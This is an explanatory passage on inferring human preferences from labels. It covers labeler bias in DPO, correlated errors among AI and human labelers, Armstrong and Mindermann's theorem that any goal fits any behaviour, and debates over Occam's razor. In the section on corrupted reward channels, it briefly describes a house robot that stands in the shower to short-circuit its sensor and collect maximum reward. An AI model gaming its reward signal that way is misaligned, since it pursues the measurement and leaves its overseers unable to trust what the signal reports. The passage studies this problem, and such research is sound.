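We can say more exactly what extra labelers add when the labels are comparisons. In their *BA-DPO* model, Ferrara and colleagues give each labeler k a separate bias θₖ toward the feature but assume that all labelers share the same reward.

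Suppose Gita, Hugo and Ines compare many pairs of answers that differ only in tone. Gita picks the confident version 50% of the time, Hugo 73% and Ines 88%. In log-odds, these rates are 0, 1 and 2. Each log-odds value is the sum of the true value of a confident tone and that labeler's bias toward it.

| What a confident tone is worth | Gita's bias | Hugo's bias | Ines's bias | Who is unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
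| −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Nobody |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Gita |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Hugo |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | Ines |

Every row predicts the same votes. The votes show that Ines's bias exceeds Hugo's by 1 and Hugo's exceeds Gita's by 1, but the average bias could be 2, 1, 0, −1 or any other number. Three labelers give three known sums and four unknowns, and a thousand labelers would give a thousand sums and 1,001 unknowns.

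Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Two labelers are linked if they have both judged some comparison in which only one answer has the feature. If chains of links join all the labelers, the votes determine every difference between two labelers' biases, but not the average of the biases. It follows that moving any part of the average into the reward does not change the probability of any judgment, just as with a single labeler.

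The proof compares two accounts that fit the votes equally well. If the second account raises the reward gap between two answers that Gita and Hugo both judged, it must lower both labelers' biases by the same amount to predict their votes. Because links connect the whole pool, every labeler's bias must shift by that amount. Without a link, the shifts could differ. If Ines had judged only other answers, for instance, the confident ones in her batch might have been better.

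Comparing labelers shows only how their behavior differs. The model assumes they share one reward, so any difference between them counts as bias. But Ines may favor confidence more than Hugo does without making a mistake if, like Tom, she is choosing lines for an actor.

The votes determine how far Ines departs from the average preference for confidence, but they don't determine the average itself, which is the part of the bias that matters for training. A language model gets no information about who cast each vote, so it cannot reproduce her departure, but it can learn the average.

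### What the correction removed

In the experiment with signed answers, each first name signaled both a gender and a race. The 60 simulated annotators were in three groups of 20, all of which favored women's names on average. Two groups favored names associated with Black people, while the third disfavored them. After ordinary DPO, nearly all signatures had the favored gender and race. The corrected training removed 81% to 95% of this shift.

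The correction did worst on race in the smaller model. One group's votes partly cancelled those of the other two, so the fitted bias was smaller than the average bias the researchers had planted, and the part the correction missed stayed in the trained model.

As the theorem implies, each annotator's biases could be estimated well from the votes, with correlations to the planted biases of 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. The estimates also predicted new votes as accurately as the planted biases did. But using a separate bias for each annotator hardly changed the trained model, whose signature rates were within about 0.01 of those from a version with a single bias for everyone.

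Methods designed to handle disagreement among annotators removed much less of the shift. One gives more weight to whichever group of annotators the model currently fits worst. It removed only 4% to 18% of the shift, since no reweighting can remove a preference that all the groups share. Another is meant to sort annotators into types and train a model for each. On the smaller language model, it put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators into one type and removed only about 9% of the shift toward women's names.

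The correction worked even though the votes don't determine the average bias, because the bias terms had a much higher learning rate than the language model. Training began with every bias at zero and the language model at its usual starting point. A change in either could explain the votes, but the bias terms changed faster and absorbed most of the shared preference. Ferrara and colleagues say that the dynamics of training, not the objective, decide this split. When they fitted a separate bias for each annotator with no shared term, the average bias moved more slowly. On the real annotators' votes, it reached only about 50% to 61% of the level it reached with a shared term.

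The correction removed about half of the added length on those votes. To check whether that was the right amount, the researchers tested how well each model's implied rewards predicted new votes. After ordinary DPO, the smaller model predicted votes about 13 percentage points better when one answer was much longer than when the lengths were similar, a sign that it had learned to favor length. The correction cut this gap to 2 points or less. A rival method that penalizes length removed 77% to 89% of the added length, but it overshot and began to favor the shorter answer. This is some evidence that removing half was sensible, but only if the annotators' preference for longer answers was a mistake.

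### Declaring a bias and choosing a zero point

The correction needs two inputs that the votes do not provide. The first is the feature to correct, which developers must name in advance and be able to detect in an answer. When Ferrara and colleagues named gender but not race, the correction removed 28% of the shift toward women's names and 1% of the shift in race. Correcting one feature can also make another worse. At its published strength, the length penalty cut answers to an average of 138 tokens, but 70% of them used formatting such as lists and headings, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO.

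The other input is an anchor, a rule that fixes how much of the shared preference counts as bias. By default, the correction keeps the feature as common as it was before preference training, which also keeps any bias the model already had. The larger model signed with a woman's name 46.5% of the time before training and 49% afterwards. The default happened to give nearly equal rates here, but a model that started at 80% would have stayed near 80%.

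Developers can instead choose a target rate. The researchers demonstrated this by further training the smaller model, after ordinary DPO, on its own signed answers, with a fixed offset and no annotators. After some calibration, the rate of women's names fell from 0.96 to 0.50 on average. With targets of 0.3 and 0.7, it reached 0.26 and 0.68. In theory, all these settings fit the original votes equally well if the average bias changes to match.

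Ferrara and colleagues consider the choice of feature as normative as the choice of anchor. They suggest that a few judgments from annotators known to be unbiased could fix the average instead, but this would require evidence beyond the annotators' votes that they are unbiased.

### Why labelers err together

The best measurements of shared error come from AI labelers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. If n labelers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

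n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The nine models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

The majority vote of the panel's nine models was right 72% of the time. Independent labelers with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a simple majority, at 70.7%.

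Groups of ten human annotators appeared to be worth four to six independent votes on such tasks, though this estimate treats annotators as interchangeable. It also measures error against what most of the 100 people said, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct and go undetected.

Two other studies found similar dependence. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested several leading models, as well as ten judges made by giving each of five smaller open-weight models two kinds of prompt.

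| Panel | Labelers | Average error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models were each 91% to 93% accurate on the main benchmark, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models, so using different companies' models did not help much. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, since the correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. But the majority vote of a mixed panel of 11 models, equivalent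 to 3.8 independent votes, was less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three leading models alone (93.3%), so adding more independent labelers is of limited use if they are much less accurate.

Hossain and colleagues did not find the cause of the correlation. When they trained three open-weight models on preferences, it fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that preference training causes it. Shared training data remains a plausible cause.

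The causes of shared error in people are less clear. Instructions are a likely cause, because a company usually gives all its labelers the same guide. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which guidelines with different levels of detail produced significantly different labels, and more detail did not always help. A guide that affects labels can shift everyone's in the same direction. But according to the paper, earlier studies did not keep the annotators, articles and interface the same to isolate the effect of the definition.

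Fatigue may make labelers disagree more than it gives them shared habits. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches. In the late batches, their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, mostly because of two annotators, which suggests that attention was slipping. Agreement also fell most steeply in those batches. We would expect it to hold up better if fatigue had given all three the same habits.

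Stressful working conditions could still affect many people in the same way, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose. In one of their illustrations, 1,000 labelers work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Their average is then only as precise as that of about 48 independent labelers. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and correlation alone would make the average less precise without shifting it in either direction.

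We could try to find the labelers who err together and count them as one. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested this with 13 AI agents built from five base models. On a test of general knowledge, six agents shared one weak base model, and each was right less than half the time. Standard methods ranked these six as the most reliable because they agreed with one another. Counting each group of agents with the same base model as roughly one vote raised accuracy from 62% to 72% on 160 questions, and from 67% to 71% on 10,000.

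But across 2,852 smaller pools drawn from four benchmarks, the same correction helped when the largest group was weaker than the other agents and hurt when it was the strongest. Agents may agree because they share a mistake or because they are right, and Berti-Equille found no statistic computed from the answers alone that could distinguish the two cases. Picking the best agent using just 20 questions with known answers beat every method of combining votes on three of the four benchmarks.

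## Splitting behavior into a goal and a way of pursuing it

More labelers give an observer more behavior to study. Christiano's easy goal inference problem (2015) assumes the observer has a complete table of what a person would do, but even that table doesn't show which entries are mistakes.

Researchers who infer goals from behavior usually assume a very simple model of error. In Christiano's examples, either the observer's readings are noisy or the person chooses at random but favors better actions. But people are not rational agents with some noise added. Evolution shaped their decisions for reproduction, so the most principled answer to what the human brain is optimizing may be "reproductive success", which is not the goal researchers want to infer. Christiano doubts that a model of human error would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behavior, and suspects that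 cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

Developers can't simply train a model of the mistakes either, because such a model is usually scored on how well it predicts behavior, and Ruth and Tom behave alike.

### Policies, rewards and planners

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) states the problem mathematically. A policy π gives the action a person takes in each situation. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns the policy that a person with those rewards would follow. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and error.

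A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Such a pair is a decomposition of the policy, and the observer's task is to find a good one. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so further observation would add nothing. Their policies are fixed rules that depend only on the current situation, which can include everything that has happened so far.

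In labeling, the items are the situations and the labels are the actions. Ruth's label on one answer has no effect on which answer she sees next, so we can treat each label separately. With four types of health answer and two labels, there are 16 policies. There are also 16 targets, if we count only which label a reward function scores higher for each type. A planner assigns one policy to each target, so there are 16¹⁶ planners, or about 18 quintillion.

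That is far more than the 16 error patterns we counted earlier. An error pattern lists only the mistakes a labeler makes in pursuing her actual goal, while a planner also specifies what she would do if she had any other goal. Ruth's planner includes how she would label if she wanted hedged answers, which her actual labels never show.

### Every goal fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their first theorem that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. Their proof, which they call trivial, is to let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

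Planners that respond to the reward function can also fit the observed labels, so the argument doesn't rely on planners that ignore it, which may seem like cheating. The correct verdicts under a given target differ from the observed labels on a particular set of items. A labeler could work out the correct verdict for whatever goal she has, then flip it on those items. Her labels would change if her goal did, and with this target as her goal, they would match the observed labels exactly.

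Conversely, any planner that can produce the observed policy does so for some reward function. The labels on Ruth's sheet fit a perfectly accurate planner if the labeler wants confident answers, and a planner that gets everything backwards if the labeler wants hedged answers. The labels rule out some planners, such as one that approves every answer regardless of the goal, but they never rule out a reward function.

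In terms of probability, the chance of seeing policy π from someone with reward function R is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(p) P(π | R, p),

where the sum runs over all planners. This has no value until the observer decides how likely each planner is. If all 18 quintillion are equally likely, then for each of the 16 targets exactly one planner in 16 produces Ruth's sheet, and the observer learns nothing about the target. Suppose instead that the observer gives a 90% chance to the perfectly accurate planner, spreads the other 10% evenly over all planners, and starts out with no view about the target. After seeing the sheet, this observer is 91% sure that the labeler wants confident answers. Nearly all of that 91% is the original 90%. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the situation to David Hume's argument that no description of what is can tell us what ought to be without a further premise.

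Even knowing the planner exactly might not be enough to identify the goal. A labeler might judge tone perfectly but be unable to judge correctness, and go by tone whenever she wants correct answers. This planner produces the same labels whether the goal is correct answers or confident answers. Ruth and Tom could share it, so an observer who knew exactly how the labeler errs might still be unable to tell which of them had done the labeling.

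### Five labelers and one sheet

Some compatible pairs are easy to construct for any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three and call them degenerate.

One pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with the indifferent planner, which always returns π. Nora is a labeler who fits this pair. She wants nothing from the labels and approves confident answers out of habit.

Another uses a reward function built from the policy itself:

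R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

R_π rewards a person for doing what the policy does, so the greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, reproduces the policy. For Ruth's sheet, R_π gives 1 for approving a confident answer or rejecting a hedged one, and 0 for the opposite labels. The greedy planner gets 1 every time. A label doesn't change which items come next, so a greedy labeler never gives up later reward for immediate reward, as a greedy person might in other settings. A greedy labeler is therefore an accurate one. The greedy planner and R_π together describe Tom, and the same method gives an accurate labeler with another goal for any sheet of labels.

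The remaining degenerate pair reverses both the planner and the rewards. We define the negative of a planner p by −p(R) = p(−R), so it does with each goal what p would do with the opposite goal. The negative of the greedy planner therefore takes the action with the lowest reward. If we also reverse the rewards, each label on the sheet is worth −1 and each alternative is worth 0, so this planner picks exactly the labels on the sheet. Otto fits this description because he wants hedged answers but always chooses the wrong label for that goal.

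The same trick works on any compatible pair, including a sensible one, because

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

Applying it to Ruth gives Vera, who wants patients to get incorrect answers and takes a confident tone as the sign that an answer is incorrect.

| Labeler | Wants | Way of labeling | Mistakes on the four types | What a helpful system would write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Correct answers | Takes confidence for correctness | 2 | Correct answers |
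| Tom | Confident answers | Accurate | 0 | Confident answers |
| Nora | Nothing | Habit | None possible | Anything |
| Otto | Hedged answers | Always picks the wrong label | 4 | Hedged answers |
| Vera | Incorrect answers | Takes confidence for incorrectness | 2 | Incorrect answers |

These match the five candidates in Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal account of the same result: a plausible pair, a fully rational one, a fully anti-rational one, an indifferent one, and the plausible pair with both signs reversed. Ruth and Vera are equally accurate by their own standards. Vera is right about confident falsehoods and hedged truths, the two types Ruth gets wrong. An observer who believes that labelers are usually right about half the time therefore has no reason to prefer one to the other.

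Tom has a counterpart even when a labeler's verdicts vary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, points out that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability always fits the observed behavior perfectly. If a labeler approves a certain kind of answer 80% of the time, approval gets a reward of log 0.8 = −0.22 and rejection gets log 0.2 = −1.61. The difference is 1.39, and σ(1.39) = 0.80, which is the observed approval rate. The formula behind DPO assigns a reward function to any trained model in a similar way.

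### A mirror world and half the maximum regret

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows how this ambiguity harms an agent that must act on rewards it observes through an unreliable channel. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

In this model, each situation s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C, which can differ between situations, turns the true reward into the observed reward, Cₛ(R(s)). A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy for the world it is actually in. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all possible worlds.

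Everitt and colleagues prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy has a worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which

R′(s) = 1 − R(s) and C′ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x).

Good situations become bad ones, and the corruption function reverses the change before the agent sees anything. The observed reward in the mirror world is

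C′ₛ(R′(s)) = Cₛ(1 − (1 − R(s))) = Cₛ(R(s)),

which is the observed reward in the original. An agent that learns from everything it sees will therefore behave in the same way in both worlds.

Suppose that a policy earns a true reward of G over t steps in the original world. It then earns t − G in the mirror. Let M be the most that any policy could earn in the original world and m the least. The most that any policy could earn in the mirror is t − m, so the two regrets are

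- original world: M − G
- mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, whatever G is, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. The theorem follows if we start from the world where this gap is widest.

For example, a system might answer 100 questions, each with two possible answers. In one world, the correct answer is worth 1 and the incorrect one 0. In a second world, these values are swapped but the labels are the same. A system that gives 70 correct answers has a regret of 30 in the first world and 70 in the second. A system that tosses a coin for each answer has an expected regret of 50 in both, and never more than 50 however the true rewards are arranged. So no method of learning from the labels has a better worst case than tossing a coin.

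This standard is very pessimistic because it ignores how likely each world is. Someone who thinks that labelers like Vera are rare should expect to do much better by assuming that the labeler is Ruth, but that belief can't come from the labels. Similarly, the robot might ignore the shower and bake cakes, but as far as it can tell, the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one.

Armstrong and Mindermann extend the theorem to behavior by replacing the corruption function with the planner and the observed reward with the observed policy. The mirror of a pair (p, R) is (−p, −R), so Ruth's mirror is Vera. A system that always answers correctly has no regret if Ruth wrote the labels and the greatest possible regret if Vera did.

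### Rescaled rewards and new environments

Researchers knew that rewards inferred from behavior are ambiguous long before they considered arbitrary planners. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) describes exactly which reward functions remain possible after unlimited demonstrations or comparisons, under several popular models of how people produce this data. Much of this ambiguity is harmless or can be removed.

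Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless part of the ambiguity from the removable part for an agent that always acts optimally. The harmless part is again the scale of the rewards and any constant added to all of them. No behavior can rule out an agent that values everything equally, because every action is optimal for it, so Amin and Singh don't require an observer to recognize such an agent.

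The removable ambiguity arises because two different rewards may lead to the same behavior in one environment. A driver who always takes the coast road may like the view or may want the fastest route. We could find out by watching her on a day when the coast road is slow. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to recover the rewards up to scale and a constant, which is the most anyone could recover.

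A less obvious example of removable ambiguity is known as reward shaping. Give each situation s an arbitrary value h(s), and replace the reward r with

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next situation, E is its expected value and β is the factor by which the agent discounts the future. This is like paying people a bonus when they enter a town and taking it back when they leave. The payments cancel out, so the agent's behavior stays the same. But if the rules for moving between situations change and the bonuses do not, they may no longer cancel, and two reward functions that used to predict the same behavior can come apart. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant.

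All of these results rely on knowing how the agent turns rewards into actions, whether by optimizing perfectly or by choosing with a known kind of randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that when the planner is unknown, watching the agent in many environments need not help. We can treat the environments as parts of one large environment, where each situation includes which part the agent is in. The agent's behavior across all of them is then a single policy, which is compatible with every reward function.

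Suppose we give the labelers a medical reference book and plenty of time. Ruth now approves the correct answers, while Tom still approves the confident ones, so we can tell them apart. But Ruth's labels would also fit an accurate labeler who wants confident answers when there is no book and correct answers when there is one. We reject this explanation because we assume that a book changes what people know and not what they want, which is a reasonable assumption but not one we got from the labels.

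### Whether the theorem is too easy

The proofs are short because they allow any planner or any corruption function. Everitt and colleagues say that their result is not surprising, since without limits on corruption, observed and true rewards have effectively no connection. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper was published at NIPS 2018, where one reviewer saw little new in its version of the theorem because the planner plays the same role as the corruption function. The reviewer advised emphasizing a different result, that preferring simple explanations does not remove the ambiguity. Another reviewer said that the ambiguity of rewards was already well known and that existing methods perform well enough despite it.

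This theorem would matter little if only absurd planners caused the ambiguity. A commenter on Armstrong's post made roughly this objection. The commenter argued that when someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when a stab in the gut was also possible, we have enough reason to discard the reversed rewards. Many other assumptions are just as natural, the commenter said, so the need for assumptions is not a strong argument against inferring rewards from behavior.

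The sandwich rules out the reversed rewards only because we already know that people don't want to be stabbed. A person who wanted to be stabbed and had the reversed planner would also make the sandwich. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious assumptions remove many reward functions, including the degenerate ones. But he said that an enormous number would remain, and that nobody had stated the necessary assumptions in enough detail to make the method work.

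Opposite goals can also fit the same behavior when both planners are sensible. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the one pair of cards that would give him four of a kind. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money, and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those two cards. Or she may want the opposite in this hand, to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them.

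We might learn which is right by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, although interpreting what she does would again require assumptions about people. We might also look at how she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice, one that estimates her chances from the cards and one that estimates them from Bob's behavior. The difference is easy to see only if the names in the programs mean what they appear to mean, and a brain has no such names to read.

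In an example from Armstrong's post, even an agent's full program doesn't settle what the agent wants. The agent presses one button repeatedly until an outsider operates a control, after which it presses a second button instead. The program fits three accounts of this behavior. The agent could want to press the first button and be overridden by the control, it could want to press the second and be unable to until the control is operated, or the control may change what it wants.

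Economists similarly worry that if they allow for mistakes, they can explain any behavior. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) answers that economists already rely on assumptions they cannot test against behavior, even when they assume people are perfectly rational.

Kőszegi and Rabin add that a modest assumption can sometimes reveal a mistake and a preference together. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times. A correct bet on heads now wins a dollar with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails wins one with probability 0.45. If we assume that a person wants money and doesn't care how coins land, but she still bets on tails, she must think tails is more likely. The alternative is that she has a taste for betting on change, which they consider wacky. If we accept that she is mistaken about coins, we can use the mistake to infer her other preferences.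 Suppose she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. She probably prefers blueberries, because she expects tails.

The formalism may also be too permissive about what counts as a preference. When Armstrong gave a talk on this work in 2020, the researcher Daniel Filan objected that the formalism treats anything that influences decisions as a possible preference, whereas in ordinary use, preferring something makes a person more inclined to choose it. Armstrong accepted that a richer notion was needed, and said adding structure had ruled out huge numbers of possibilities but had not gone nearly far enough.

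Later work has mostly accepted the theorem and looked for the missing information elsewhere. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites both no-free-lunch results and concludes that a method must either assume how people turn rewards into behavior or learn it from cases where the rewards are known. People seem to do something similar every day, since they often agree about what someone wants and where that person has gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann take that agreement as evidence that people share assumptions about goals and mistakes that they did not learn from behavior alone.

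## Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem treats contrived and sensible explanations of behavior alike, but when several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a habit called Occam's razor. Many scientists and philosophers consider simplicity one of the main criteria for choosing between theories, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*. If the simplest account of a labeler's behavior were also the true one, an observer could tell Ruth from Tom.

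### How simplicity helps learning

Other kinds of learning have no-free-lunch theorems too. If every pattern is equally likely, past observations are no guide to future ones, and no method of learning beats any other on average. Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, gives four measurements of two quantities: when X is 1, 3, 4 and 9, Y is 2, 6, 8 and 18. The obvious rule is Y = 2X, which predicts that Y is 10 when X is 5. But the rule

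Y = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9)

also fits all four measurements, and it predicts −22. Other rules fit too, and between them they predict every possible number. We expect 10 because Y = 2X is the simplest, and if the world mostly follows simple rules, we will mostly be right.

The usual measure of a hypothesis's simplicity is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the hypothesis. A common way to turn this into probabilities is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit, so a hypothesis that is 10 bits shorter than its rival starts out about 1,000 times as likely.

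### A thousand labels

Suppose a labeler who wants correct answers judges 1,000 answers and makes random mistakes on 5% of them. We already have the answers and know which are correct, so we only need to describe her labels. Listing every label would take 1,000 bits, at one bit each. We could instead write the rule "approve correct answers", which might take 20 bits, and list the 50 exceptions.

Picking out one answer in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so 50 would take about 500. But the order of the list doesn't matter, which saves more than 200. The standard formula gives

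1,000 × (−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95) ≈ 286 bits.

The whole sheet therefore takes about 306 bits instead of 1,000.

We could also suppose that the labeler made no mistakes and that her target includes all 50 exceptions. For one sheet, this description is the same length, because the 286 bits just move from the list of errors into the target. But when she labels the same answers again, her random mistakes mostly fall on different answers. With the simple target, listing them takes another 286 bits. The target with built-in exceptions differs from the new sheet on about 95 answers, roughly half of them old exceptions that did not recur and half of them new ones, and listing those takes about 453 bits. Its total description is now 167 bits longer, and the gap grows with each new sheet.

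Now suppose the 50 mistakes have a pattern. The labeler approves any answer that cites a study, and 50 of the incorrect answers do. Instead of listing the mistakes, we can write "also approve answers that cite a study", which might take 15 bits.

| Account of the labels | Bits for the target | Bits for errors on the first sheet | Extra bits for the second sheet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random mistakes* | | | | |
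| Wants correct answers | 20 | 286 | 286 | 592 |
| Wants correct answers, with 50 exceptions | 306 | 0 | 453 | 759 |
| *Mistakes about studies* | | | | |
| Wants correct answers, but is fooled by citations | 20 | 15 | 0 | 35 |
| Wants answers that are correct or cite a study | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

The rule about studies adds the same length to the description whether we count it as an error or as part of the target. In a real program, one account might need a bit or two more than the other, but which one would depend on the programming language, and more sheets would not change the difference.

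Choosing the simpler explanation can even lead to the wrong answer. A complete description of Tom is that he wants confident answers and judges them accurately. A description of Ruth must also mention correctness, although this makes no difference to any label. An observer who always chose the shorter description would therefore choose Tom, even if Ruth had filled in the sheet.

The observer might do better by watching more of Ruth's life. If she checks the leaflet before giving her children medicine, her interest in correct answers explains the checking in a way that a love of confident ones does not. We could still say that she wants correct answers at home and confident ones at work, but that account is longer, so simplicity would favor the true one over this rival. It is harder to say whether simplicity would favor the true account over every rival, given everything a person does.

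### Short descriptions of the wrong goal

The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann is that simplicity doesn't solve the problem even then. They measure the description length of a whole decomposition, the planner and the reward function together, and start from six basic operations:

- pair a planner with a reward of zero
- pair a reward function with the greedy planner
- apply a planner to a reward function to get a policy
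- reverse the signs of both planner and reward function
- turn a policy into a planner that always returns it
- turn a policy into a reward function that rewards following it

Chaining these operations turns any account of a person into one of the degenerate pairs. To get from Ruth to Tom, we apply Ruth's planner to her goal to get her labels, then pair the greedy planner with a goal that rewards exactly those labels. This takes a few lines in most programming languages. The greedy planner, for example, is a loop that tries each action and keeps the best so far.

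Description length depends on the language, though. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible account of a person and every other account takes millions of symbols. Switching between two languages changes all description lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Because no definition of a reasonable language is agreed on, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if turning any pair into one of its degenerate counterparts, or into its negative, never adds more than c bits. A language is reasonable if c is intuitively small.

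They prove in Proposition 7 that, in a c-reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits the policy. This is because running the simplest pair gives the policy, and building a degenerate pair from the policy adds at most c bits. If the shortest account of a person took a million bits and c were 100, an account like Tom's would take at most 1,000,100 bits.

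By Proposition 8, the description lengths of any pair and its negative differ by at most c bits. Reversing the signs turns Ruth into Vera, who wants incorrect answers, and reversing them again turns Vera back into Ruth, so neither account can be much longer than the other.

The proofs of both propositions follow almost directly from the definition of a c-reasonable language. The informal step is the claim that ordinary languages meet this definition with a small c, which seems hard to dispute given how short the operations are.

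Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. One counts running time as well as length, which seems to penalize Tom's account. His greedy planner finds the best label by checking the reward for each possible label, and each check runs the whole policy again. Nora wants nothing and labels out of habit, so her planner runs the policy only once. Tom's account can nearly match hers if his planner can read the program that computes the rewards, detect that it contains the policy, and run the policy directly.

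Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, since Tom has a very simple planner and Nora has the simplest possible reward function. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude both Tom and Nora, but it would still allow a labeler who acts like Nora on some questions and like Tom on the rest.

### The part that is not proved

Under Proposition 7, the sensible account could still be the simplest. Occam's razor would then favor it, but by at most c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is unlikely. Their Conjecture 9 is that a sensible account of a human policy is not close to the minimum length. They argue for this but don't prove it, partly because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

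They first argue that human irrationality is more complicated than it seems. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible account of a person must include this bias, which psychologists call anchoring. It must also specify how strong the bias is in each situation and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate accounts, in which Tom never makes a mistake and Otto always makes the worst possible choice, contain no such detail.

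They also argue that interpreting a person's behavior involves many choices. Americans and Indians have explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In experiments on a famous puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any account of someone's goals and mistakes would therefore also include information about whoever gives it. People have tried to explain human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method, which is some evidence that none exists.

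### An objection from physics

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that these arguments would also show that Occam's razor can't find the laws of physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain behavior by combining a planner with a reward function. Physics has degenerate explanations too. The initial conditions could be a void, with a single law that lists everything that will ever happen, or they could be the complete list of events, with laws that do nothing. Both explanations are at most slightly longer than the shortest way of generating the events, yet few people conclude from this that Occam's razor fails in physics.

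Kokotajlo proposed, as an alternative to Conjecture 9, that the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the person's behavior. A degenerate pair would then be slightly longer, because its program would have to contain the sensible pair to produce the policy. This proposal is consistent with Proposition 7.

He also argued that none of the arguments for Conjecture 9 counts against this alternative. The sensible account may be very complicated, but so is human behavior, and what matters is whether something shorter than the account produces that behavior. The account contains information that the behavior lacks, but so does every program that generates the behavior. No one has found a complete version of the account, but physicists have not found a complete theory either.

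One commenter replied that predicting behavior and decomposing it are different tasks. Simplicity can help with prediction, in psychology as in physics. The decomposition matters only when we ask what would happen if one part changed, and the commenter thought that a decomposition chosen only for simplicity and accurate prediction would probably get this wrong, even in physics. If splitting physics into laws and initial conditions did give the right answers, it would be because physics really does work by simple laws that hold whatever the initial state. The commenter would be astonished if people's behavior came from trying to maximize a reward function in their heads.

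The commenter added that if N decompositions are about equally simple, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is roughly 1 in N. Kokotajlo answered that the small differences in simplicity matter. A theory with a pointless twist is always slightly longer than the same theory without it, he argued, so a search for the shortest theory finds the plain version first.

Armstrong also rejected the comparison with physics. Physicists try to work out what happens, including what would happen in other circumstances, which corresponds to working out a person's policy. A physicist with unlimited data and reasoning power would be finished at that point, but someone who knew a person's policy perfectly would still have to decide which parts of it were mistakes.

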